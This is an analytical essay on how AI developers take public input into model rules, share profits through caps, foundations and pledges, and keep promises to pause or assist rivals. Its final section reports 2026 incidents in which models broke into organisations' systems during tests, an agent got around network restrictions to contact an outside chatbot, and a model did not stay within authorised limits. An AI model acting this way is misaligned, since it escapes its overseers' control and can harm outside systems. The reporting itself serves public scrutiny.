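Three days after the May post, OpenAI's charity offered ten grants of $100,000 for trials of democratic ways to decide what rules AI should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) required each team to involve at least 500 people and publish its findings and code. OpenAI supplied eight questions, such as when an assistant should offer emotional support, and let teams add their own. It said the results were not binding, "at least for now", and that finding better methods mattered more than the answers.

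OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) gives some encouraging results from the ten teams that won grants, out of nearly 1,000 that applied. One team, Collective Dialogues, had Americans draft guidelines on subjects including vaccines, and every guideline won more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. People who took part in a discussion also became more likely to think the public could help guide AI.

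Other results would make a binding vote harder to defend. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which would favor the companies. Collective Dialogues always had a few participants who thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and a majority vote overrode them. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news site, struggled to transcribe discussions because speech recognition worked poorly in local languages.

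OpenAI chose the questions for most of this work, but not for every early trial. According to a transcript from PDIS, a digital unit of Taiwan's government, 1,000 Americans helped set the agenda for an online forum that OpenAI supported in June 2023. In January 2024 OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models.

### A survey on the Model Spec

The most obvious document for the team to work on was the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI published a first draft in May 2024. Its *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) says the draft was based on the company's existing documents, research and experience. OpenAI then ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) says the studies informed some changes but did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

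OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reports on a fuller exercise. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English, roughly a third of them in the United States. It picked prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the choices. OpenAI had one of its own models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which participants did not review themselves, and compared the two sets of rankings.

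They agreed about 80% of the time. If the figure counts pairs of answers, as OpenAI's list of limitations seems to imply, random rankings would agree half the time. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had trained the ranking model on human preference data, and that this probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what the model had learned about people's preferences rather than the rules OpenAI had written.

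The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned them into proposals in two ways. A model searched for new wording that would bring its rankings closer to the participants', and a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which proposals to accept. Nobody asked the participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

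*OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), from the AI news site LLMBase, summarised the outcome. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted models to tailor political content to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. OpenAI put off a decision on erotica for consenting adults.

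If that summary is right, the public changed the wording of a rule but not a principle. OpenAI had warned that public input was less likely to change its higher-ranking rules. Its refusal on political content was still defensible, because participants had ranked answers to one prompt at a time and the study was not designed to make them think about wider effects such as mass persuasion. The decision on erotica is harder to attribute to any public process. That October, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer it to verified adults, and OpenAI later postponed the launch.

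The accepted changes probably reached people who use ChatGPT. OpenAI issued new versions of the Spec in September, October and December 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a framework for training and evaluating models. But OpenAI's separate usage policy overrides the Spec when the two conflict, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), so OpenAI could use that policy to get around even a binding public vote on the Spec.

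### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic trained a model on rules that members of the public had helped to write, which OpenAI did not attempt in its survey. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies how to involve the public in decisions about technology. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) explained the work by citing a growing consensus that developers "should not be the sole deciders" of how language models behave.

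Anthropic already trained its models with a written list of principles, which it called a constitution. In this method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and Anthropic uses these choices to train the model further. Changing the list therefore changes the model, without thousands of people grading its answers.

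The organisers recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, and screened them for some familiarity with AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied some initial statements and removed new ones that were hateful, irrelevant or repetitive. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns, although most statements had wide support in both.

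Turning the votes into a constitution took a lot of judgement. Staff kept statements that both groups supported, merged those that overlapped, and reworded them as instructions for comparing answers. For instance, they had to change a demand that AI should not say racist things into an instruction to choose the less racist answer. They left out statements that split the groups, such as whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. This made the constitution easier to defend, but these are the questions on which it matters most who decides.

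About half of the ideas in the public's version also appeared in Anthropic's version. The public put more weight on balanced information and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. They also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's version described bad behaviour to avoid.

Anthropic then trained two small models in the same way, one on each constitution. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who compared their answers found them about equally helpful and harmless. The two models had similar political leanings, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories, particularly on disability and physical appearance.

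The experiment weakens one practical argument against public rules, because using the public's version made the model no worse on anything these tests measured. It provides less evidence about what would happen if the public wanted something that Anthropic strongly opposed or that would lose it customers. The participants were also all American, while people use Claude around the world.

Anthropic did not release the model trained on the public constitution. But in March 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, about respecting the rights of people with disabilities, to the constitution for Claude 3. This is the clearest known case of a rule from a public exercise reaching a widely used model, though Anthropic chose the principle and was not obliged to use any.

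### Meta's forums

Meta paid for longer discussion than OpenAI's survey or Anthropic's vote had allowed. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran Meta's community forums using deliberative polling. In this method, a representative sample of people answers a survey, then reads material with arguments for and against each proposal. They discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts, and answer the same survey again. The second survey records what people think after learning about the subject, whereas an ordinary poll often records a first reaction.

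In October 2023 the lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for an online discussion of AI chatbots. Majorities in every country accepted chatbots that used past conversations or behaved like humans, as long as the company told people about it. A second forum in 2024 had nearly 900 participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. They discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, and how far these agents should adapt to a person's tastes and emotions.

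Meta chose the forums' subjects and did not promise to adopt the results. Whether it adopted them is also hard to check. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no detailed public specification for how Meta's models should behave, so outsiders cannot compare the rules before and after a forum. Even if they could, following the participants' advice on personalised, humanlike chatbots would not show that Meta had changed its plans, because it already wanted to build them.

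In August 2025 Reuters obtained an internal document of more than 200 pages containing Meta's rules for what its chatbots could say. The rules, which Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved, allowed chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Reuters' questions therefore had a more visible effect on Meta's rules than either forum did.

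In 2025, Stanford's lab extended the method to a forum on AI agents in which several companies took part, including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. This gave each company less control over the questions and lets the public compare the companies' responses, but the results were still only advice.

### Who writes the rules now

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude's list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains the character and values it wants the model to have. The company's staff, led by the philosopher Amanda Askell, wrote the constitution and took comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. In its account of the drafting, Anthropic does not describe a public vote like the one in 2023.

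In December 2025 Anthropic consulted far more people than it had two years earlier. It used an AI interviewer to ask more than 80,000 Claude users about their lives and what they hoped for and feared from AI. But these users were not a cross-section of the public, and Anthropic did not ask them to choose rules.

OpenAI's staff still decide what goes into the Model Spec, though the company names collective alignment as one source of feedback. The Future of Life Institute found no detailed specification for Google DeepMind's or xAI's models, so the public could not read the rules they would be commenting on.

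OpenAI has begun to use the word "democratic" differently. In 2023 the word referred to a new process for deciding how AI behaves. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offered ideas for others to "choose among through the democratic process", which seems to mean ordinary politics. Its *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) said that governments, workers, the public and others should shape AI's future, not any one company. OpenAI's June 2026 policy agenda put democratisation first among its principles, but did not propose letting the public set rules for the company's models.

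There is a good case for leaving such decisions to governments, which voters can remove and which can bind every company at once. But companies also try to influence governments. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* objected that OpenAI was now proposing "mechanisms for public input" and other safeguards after lobbying against a California bill with similar ones.

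### Market research or a first step?

Much of this looks like market research, in which a company picks a sample, asks people which answers they prefer, and uses the results if they suit its plans. By contrast, the campaign group One Project argues in *How to Make AI* that even a perfectly obedient AI would leave open whose objectives it should serve, and that the public should set the rules. Liebeskind wrote in The New Atlantis that Altman was putting himself in a position to "decide who will get to decide". OpenAI's survey fits that description, since OpenAI picked the prompts and judged the proposals.

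The comparison is slightly unfair to the companies. OpenAI released its survey data and explained why it rejected popular proposals, which firms rarely do with research on their customers. Stanford's forums gave people time and evidence to change their minds.

OpenAI answers the objection by saying that trials have to come first. It called its grants "stepping stones" and warned against "participation washing", or consulting people for show. This was a strong reply in 2023, when nobody had shown that a mixed group of people could agree on usable rules, or that a model trained on them would work well. Anthropic's experiment gave good evidence on both points within months, but OpenAI's survey two years later was no larger and gave participants no more power. None of the three companies has said what result would persuade it to hold a binding vote.

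Liebeskind doubts that deliberation can work here at all. She imagines a summit in 1712, after the first successful steam engine, at which monarchs and peasants try to agree on rules for the Industrial Revolution. She argues that people deliberate slowly and badly about problems they have not yet seen. This is a serious problem for decisions about unreleased models, whose dangers may be unfamiliar even to their developers. It matters less for chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people have used for years and whose rules OpenAI revises every few months.

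Meta already tried binding votes when it was called Facebook. In 2009 it promised to let users vote on policy changes, and to follow the result if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed a set of changes that included ending the votes. Facebook had about a billion users, so some 300 million would have had to vote for the result to be binding. The company then abolished the voting system.

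A representative sample of a few hundred people would avoid the turnout problem, because they could decide on the public's behalf, as jurors do. A company could start with one narrow question, let an independent body write the briefing material, and promise in advance to adopt any answer that was legal and passed a published safety test. This would test whether the company would abide by a decision it disliked, which none of the trials by OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta has done.

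## Promises to share the profits

A developer can share the profits from its models even if it alone makes the decisions about them. If one company built AGI, it could sell work that people now do in almost every industry, and it might earn more than any company ever has. Ordinarily its shareholders would own all of that profit, and people who lost their jobs to the technology would get only what governments taxed and redistributed. OpenAI proposed dividing such profits differently in 2019, when its business had around 100 employees and was not yet working on commercial products.

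### The profit cap

When OpenAI put a business under its charity that year, it let investors and employees earn returns up to a limit and promised everything above that limit to the charity. The limit for its first investors was 100 times their investment. In an example from TechCrunch, someone who invested $10 million would reach the limit after receiving $1 billion.

Very few investments return close to 100 times the amount invested, so the cap would have mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most successful companies in history. OpenAI expected that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff. The charity would then have received most of the profit from AGI.

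Later investors got different terms. Microsoft, which invested in July 2019, was not part of the 100-times round, according to Fortune (2019). *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post, says that OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor instead of using a formula, and that Altman described the cap in 2021 as "single digits now". Because OpenAI kept these terms private, outsiders could not calculate how much investors could receive before the charity received anything.

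OpenAI also loosened the cap before it removed it. In 2023 The Economist reported a rule change that would raise the 100-times limit by 20% a year from 2025. If the increases compounded, the limit would exceed 600 times after ten years. OpenAI had allowed for such changes in 2019, when it wrote that it "may update our implementation as the world changes".

The investors had good reason to want the cap changed, because it was close to costing them money for the first time. If OpenAI was worth about $3 billion in 2019, its first backers would have reached the cap of 100 times their money when its value reached $300 billion in 2025, ignoring the effect of later share issues.

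### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed a similar promise that any AI company could make. Before it had a serious chance of enormous profits, the company would commit to donating part of any profits it could not have earned without a transformative breakthrough in AI. The money could pay for retraining or for a kind of "unemployability insurance" for people whose work AI had replaced.

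The proposal measures a company's profits against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The rates work like income tax brackets.

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in that bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the rest. The total is $488 billion, slightly less than a tenth of its profit.

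The promise is cheap if a company makes it early. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that for a company with a 1% chance of such profits, the expected cost in 2019 was about $649 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They argued that the low expected cost also makes the clause lawful, because American courts judge a corporate gift by what it was likely to cost when the directors agreed to it. They compared the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth little. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them.

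O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxation might be better overall than a windfall clause, but pointed out that a company can sign a clause without waiting for a political majority, and that the money can go to people in other countries. *Democratising AI* (2023) calls the clause a middle way, useful if taxes turn out to be insufficient. O'Keefe and colleagues also acknowledged that a company might use accounting tricks to avoid paying, and that they had not worked out who should distribute the money. No frontier AI developer appears to have signed a windfall clause.

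### What the charity gained and lost in 2025

OpenAI removed the profit cap in October 2025, as part of the restructuring it had negotiated with two attorneys general. Investors, employees and the OpenAI Foundation now hold ordinary shares, with no limit on what they can earn. The Foundation received about 26% of the company and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the company's value reaches a certain milestone. According to Transformer, OpenAI did not say how many shares the warrant covers.

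A simple calculation shows what the charity exchanged. Let V be all the value that OpenAI ever produces for its owners, and let C be the most that investors and employees could have collected under their caps. The cap put investors and employees first, so the charity would have received V − C, or nothing if V was smaller than C. With its stake, it receives 0.26V. The cap is better for the charity if

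V − C > 0.26V, which means V > C ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 × C.

The table uses an invented figure of $500 billion for C.

| Total value (V) | Charity's part under the cap | Charity's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | Nothing | $104 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

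The stake is therefore a better deal than the cap if OpenAI does moderately well, but a much worse one if OpenAI earns the sort of money the cap was designed for. Nobody outside the company knows the value of C. Musk argued in his lawsuit that investors could have collected more than $250 billion before the charity received any surplus. If C were $250 billion, the cap would have become the better deal once OpenAI was worth about $338 billion, which is well below the restructuring's valuation of around $500 billion.

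Before the deal closed, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left the Foundation with more than half the shares. OpenAI replied to such criticism that the warrant left the Foundation "positioned to be the single largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success". Microsoft held slightly more of the company than the Foundation did when the deal closed, so this claim depends on the warrant, whose size is secret.

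The calculation's most important omission is that V might differ between the two cases. The best defence of the deal is that investors had made their money conditional on ending the old structure, and without that money OpenAI might have built and earned less. But if OpenAI would have been worth $1 trillion with the cap, and C was $500 billion, removing the cap would have to raise its value to about $1.9 trillion before the charity came out ahead.

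C would also have grown with each new investment, even if the investors had accepted a cap, because their claims would have ranked ahead of the charity's. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. If those investors had agreed to a cap of five times their money, they alone would have added $610 billion to C.

Each funding round also dilutes the Foundation's stake, but the warrant could increase it. At the end of 2025 the Foundation valued these rights to further shares at $26.8 billion, on top of $140.2 billion in shares it already owned, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That estimate of the rights' value at the time does not show how many shares the Foundation might eventually get.

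One advantage of the stake is that the charity can use its shares to pay for grants now, whereas under the cap it might have waited decades for its first dollar. Not For Private Gain, which criticised the restructuring, counts this as a benefit.

The stake also looks generous compared with the windfall clause. A charity entitled to 26% of a company's profits would receive more than the clause provides unless the company earned over 13% of gross world product in a year. However, the cap could have given the charity nearly everything in that extreme case, when who gets the money would matter most. OpenAI dropped the cap before it had led to any known payment to the charity.

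### What the OpenAI Foundation has paid

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $167 billion. The New York Times reported on 1 December 2026 that this made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. Almost all of its wealth is in OpenAI shares.

Its giving has grown much more slowly. OpenAI's nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024. In 2025 it announced a $50 million programme for community organisations. The programme's first grants totalled $40.5 million and went to 208 nonprofits, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In October 2025 the nonprofit committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", which covers making AI safer and preparing society for its dangers. WTOP notes that this commitment had no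 time frame.

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation promised to give at least $1 billion over the following year. It has also committed $250 million for work and the economy. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). It approved the promised amount ahead of schedule, but many recipients are still waiting for their money.

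At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would need 25 years to spend the $25 billion. Not For Private Gain compares the Foundation's budget with the 5% of assets that American law requires a private foundation to spend each year. The Foundation is a different kind of charity and is exempt from this rule, but 5% of its roughly $200 billion in assets would be $10 billion. Critics find the pace especially strange because Altman has said he expects AGI soon.

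Some of the delay is reasonable. The Foundation is still hiring, and its OpenAI shares are not yet listed, so it cannot sell them as easily as the Gates Foundation sells its investments. A new funder that tried to give away $10 billion in its first year would probably waste a lot of it. These reasons will weaken once OpenAI is public and the Foundation has had time to hire.

The Foundation may also be paying for things that OpenAI would otherwise have paid for itself. In June 2026 it became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be using company money to fund their partnerships. If OpenAI would have done the same, the Foundation's contribution saved the company money without giving the public anything extra. Not For Private Gain raises the same worry about OpenAI's proposal that AI companies give the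 US government 5% of their equity, since OpenAI has not said whether its 5% would come from the Foundation's shares.

### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledges

Anthropic never had a profit cap. On 18 October 2026, a month before its listing, it announced it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*, the fund could receive another 2% of the shares for every 50% the company's value rises above a baseline, if Anthropic's board agrees. Anthropic said the fund would not use its shares for lobbying or political donations.

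UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives the baseline as the listing price of $83 a share. The first increase would come at $124.50. If Anthropic measures every step from the same baseline, as the published descriptions suggest, the next three would come at $166, $207.50 and $249. If the share price tripled, the fund could therefore hold 5% + (4 × 2%) = 13% of the shares. If Anthropic instead measured each 50% rise from the previous step, tripling would bring only two increases and a total of 9%.

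Both figures assume that the board approves every increase and that the fund has not yet given away any shares. On the first reading, the fund owns a larger percentage of the company as its value rises, which is a weak version of what OpenAI's cap was meant to do. But the cap entitled the charity to the surplus, and Anthropic's board can refuse to add anything beyond the first 5%.

Anthropic's seven founders made a separate promise to give away 80% of their wealth. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values this pledge at $112 billion at the listing price, which would leave the founders about $28 billion between them. The pledge's value changes with the share price, which fell below $83 within days of the listing on 19 November, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

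Employees can also pledge shares, and about half of employees do. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff, and has reserved more than 550 million shares for this matching. Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to public purposes through these contributions, the fund and the founders' pledges. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar stake in OpenAI, but it already owns those shares, while most of Anthropic's 20% is still a promise.

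The founders' pledges are voluntary, and Dagens PS points out that the founders can withdraw them. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". A founder could make the promise harder to break by transferring the shares now. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money was part of Anthropic's early funding, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025, according to their spokesperson. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so it is too early to tell whether they will keep their promises.

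The Public Benefit Fund has not announced any payment of its own. UA.News describes $200 million for research on AI's effects on workers as the fund's first commitment, but Fortune (2026) had already reported the $200 million in June, four months before Anthropic announced the fund. Anthropic also gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco in November, but said the money did not come from the fund.

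### Who decides where the money goes

The OpenAI Foundation's board decides how to give its money, and nearly all the board's members are also directors of the company. The managers it has hired include Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the grants for AI resilience, and Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president. Jacob Trefethen, who runs the health grants, came from another grant-maker. In 2025 OpenAI asked a commission that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta how the nonprofit should give its money. The commission recommended consulting communities affected by AI, but its advice was not binding.

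The Foundation is nevertheless a charity, and an attorney general can sue if its directors misuse its assets. Anthropic's fund is less separate from the company, because it is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Moving shares into the fund therefore does not benefit the public until the shares, or money from selling them, go to somebody else. In October Anthropic promised to explain later how it would govern the fund. An independent board, or terms that prevented Anthropic from taking the shares back, would make the promise much stronger.

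Anthropic says it chose this form for its flexibility. In its announcement, quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), it mentioned large donations to nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations". The second could mean sending cash to people who have lost work because of AI. They could spend the money as they chose, though Anthropic would still decide who received it.

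The founders and employees choose their own causes. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the employees' money will go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where donations do the most good. Some of the groups that study AI safety also assess or criticise Anthropic, which may be harder if they depend on gifts of its stock. Some employees may put their shares into donor-advised funds, which can hold the money for years before any charity receives it.

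None of these arrangements gives the public a say over the technology, because rights to a company's profits are separate from control of the company. The OpenAI Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the company's directors through its Class N shares. If it gave up its Class N shares instead, it could remain the richest charity in the country but would have no more say over a model's release than any other large shareholder. Anthropic's founders can also give away stock without giving up control.

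Sharing the profits can make it harder for the Foundation's directors to use their control of OpenAI for the mission. The Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026. If the directors delayed a model for safety reasons and OpenAI's value fell by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion, twice what it planned to give away in a year. The directors must put the mission first on safety, but they could easily persuade themselves that grants for medical research also serve the mission.

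Musk responded to Anthropic's announcement by recommending "giving the shares directly to the public". The company would then no longer choose which causes benefit. But if Anthropic handed out the fund's stake as ordinary Class A shares, the founders could still outvote the new owners.

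## Promises to stop, slow down or help a rival

Sharing profits doesn't prevent a developer from racing to build AGI first. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to hold back in some circumstances. OpenAI's 2018 Charter includes a stop-and-assist clause, a promise to stop competing with a careful rival that gets close to AGI first and to help it instead. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

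### What the stop-and-assist clause requires

In the Charter, OpenAI said it worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety. It promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

The Charter doesn't say what "value-aligned" means. It could mean that the project wants AGI to benefit everyone, or that its AI systems reliably do what people intend. Any developer can claim the first, and most do. "Safety-conscious" is even vaguer, because a project can think hard about safety and still take risks that OpenAI considers reckless. The clause doesn't say who decides whether a rival qualifies, so in practice OpenAI does, and it could easily find fault with a company it had spent years competing against.

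OpenAI said the clause might apply, for example, when a rival has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", where success means building AGI. Suppose OpenAI put a rival's chance of doing this within two years at 55% and its own at 60%. The rival would pass the two-year test, but OpenAI could argue that the rival was not going to build AGI first. Altman expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, so he is unlikely to conclude that a competitor is ahead.

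OpenAI called the example only "typical", so it could wait for a higher probability. The clause also seems to assume that one project will be clearly ahead. It gives no guidance on whom OpenAI should help if several careful projects are close at the same time.

A promise to stop competing with one project is also narrower than a promise to stop building AI. The Charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". The rival would have to accept these, and it might not want a competitor's staff in its laboratory. In 2018 OpenAI had a good reason to leave the details open, since nobody knew which organisations would be close to AGI or what help they would need. That reason is much weaker now that OpenAI can name its main competitors.

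### Whether the clause still stands

OpenAI is not known to have published any plan for carrying out the clause. In 2023 the company cited the clause and its cap on investors' returns as evidence that its structure gave it the right incentives. It has since removed the cap. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it was still committed to the clause and describe any preparations for carrying it out.

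OpenAI came closest to joining forces with a rival in November 2023, when its directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic. They are not known to have invoked the clause, and the talks began because OpenAI was in crisis, not because Anthropic was about to build AGI.

The principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 do not include the clause, but they did not cancel the Charter, which is still on OpenAI's website and is part of the terms agreed with the attorneys general. OpenAI also promised in the new principles to be open about when, how and why its operating principles change, and it has not announced that it is dropping the clause. Euronews (2026) therefore went too far in taking the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project.

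OpenAI's new principles include something loosely similar to that promise. OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This is a prediction that doesn't specify what would trigger such cooperation, and it doesn't involve OpenAI giving up its position to anyone.

Altman has since made an argument that counts against the clause. Euronews quotes him as writing that AGI has a "ring of power" to it, and that the only solution is to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. Combining the staff and computers of two leading developers would concentrate a lot of power, which OpenAI also promised in the Charter to avoid. That would be reasonable grounds for amending the clause openly. The promise remains in the Charter, but there is no public sign that anyone at OpenAI is preparing to keep it.

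### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were and set stricter safeguards for each higher level. Anthropic promised that if it could not get the safeguards ready in time, it would pause training more capable models until the safeguards were ready. The promise did not ordinarily depend on what competitors were doing.

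Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed that. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

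This is a serious argument, especially if the pause would be long and the competitors careless. But Anthropic already had many competitors in 2023, when it made the original promise, and a promise to pause is most needed when competition gives a company reasons not to pause. The new condition may also rarely be met. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that American frontier developers "are rarely more than a few months apart", and a few months may not count as a significant lead.

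Anthropic's broader defence is what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", the idea that a company with good safety practices attracts staff and customers, so its rivals copy the practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei concedes that this works better for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". Someone who thought those standards were nearly good enough could accept it.

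Version 3.0 replaces the firm promise with more disclosure. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with its plans for future safety work, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The report explains Anthropic's decisions on whether to continue developing and releasing models, given their risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive each report, and outside reviewers can examine it. This could help the trustees, who otherwise learn about risks mainly by asking. But Anthropic is not obliged to stop if it reports a serious risk.

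Anthropic describes the RSP as voluntary. In December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and other laws. OpenAI also keeps its legal obligations and its wider promises in separate documents.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped some of their work in 2026. The table covers two kinds of training. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns by predicting text. Reinforcement learning comes later, when the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards it for doing well.

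| Company and date | What stopped | How long | What triggered it | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some work on Astra, reinforcement learning for models nearing release, and the largest planned training run | Two weeks for reinforcement learning; the largest run restarted on 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity | Not disclosed |
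| Anthropic, summer (announced 31 August) | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and the riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks | Came after its models broke into three organisations' systems during tests | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | No end date announced | An agent got around network restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot | A "real competitive cost", with no figure |
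| OpenAI, October (reported 28 September) | The planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date known | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | Unknown, but presumably lost sales |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | No incident, according to Anthropic | Not disclosed |

OpenAI and Anthropic announced most of these pauses themselves. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report about GPT-6.1 Astra. News agencies differ on what triggered the September pause. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, attributed it to the agent that contacted a chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

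OpenAI soon ended its August pause. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra the following week. In September it said it would resume work only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Its 30 November essay mentions this pause without saying whether it is over. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* says that OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing advanced models after September, on the grounds that they meant to slow down rather than stop. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 and put off pretraining their successor.

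Most of these pauses came after something had gone wrong. A company whose agents are escaping has selfish reasons to stop, such as lawsuits and worried customers. But OpenAI could have kept training while it looked for a fix, just as it had kept running evaluations in early July despite warning signs. In August it accepted a delay to its largest training run, which was a real change of behaviour. It is harder to say whether OpenAI fell behind its rivals, because Anthropic had also stopped some work that summer.

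The November delay is the best evidence that a developer will slow down without an accident forcing it to. Anthropic wanted to protect its model weights better and improve alignment, which means getting models to behave as their developers intend. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic was also reviewing its training data and had begun to require tightly restricted computers for its most sensitive models. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Small-scale research continued during the delay.

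WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, describes a recent study in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, six weeks of progress equals about twelve weeks of the previous year's, which supports Amodei's description of the delay as substantial. But if Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of the year and worked at the doubled speed for the other 46, it would still advance about 1.8 times as fast as before.

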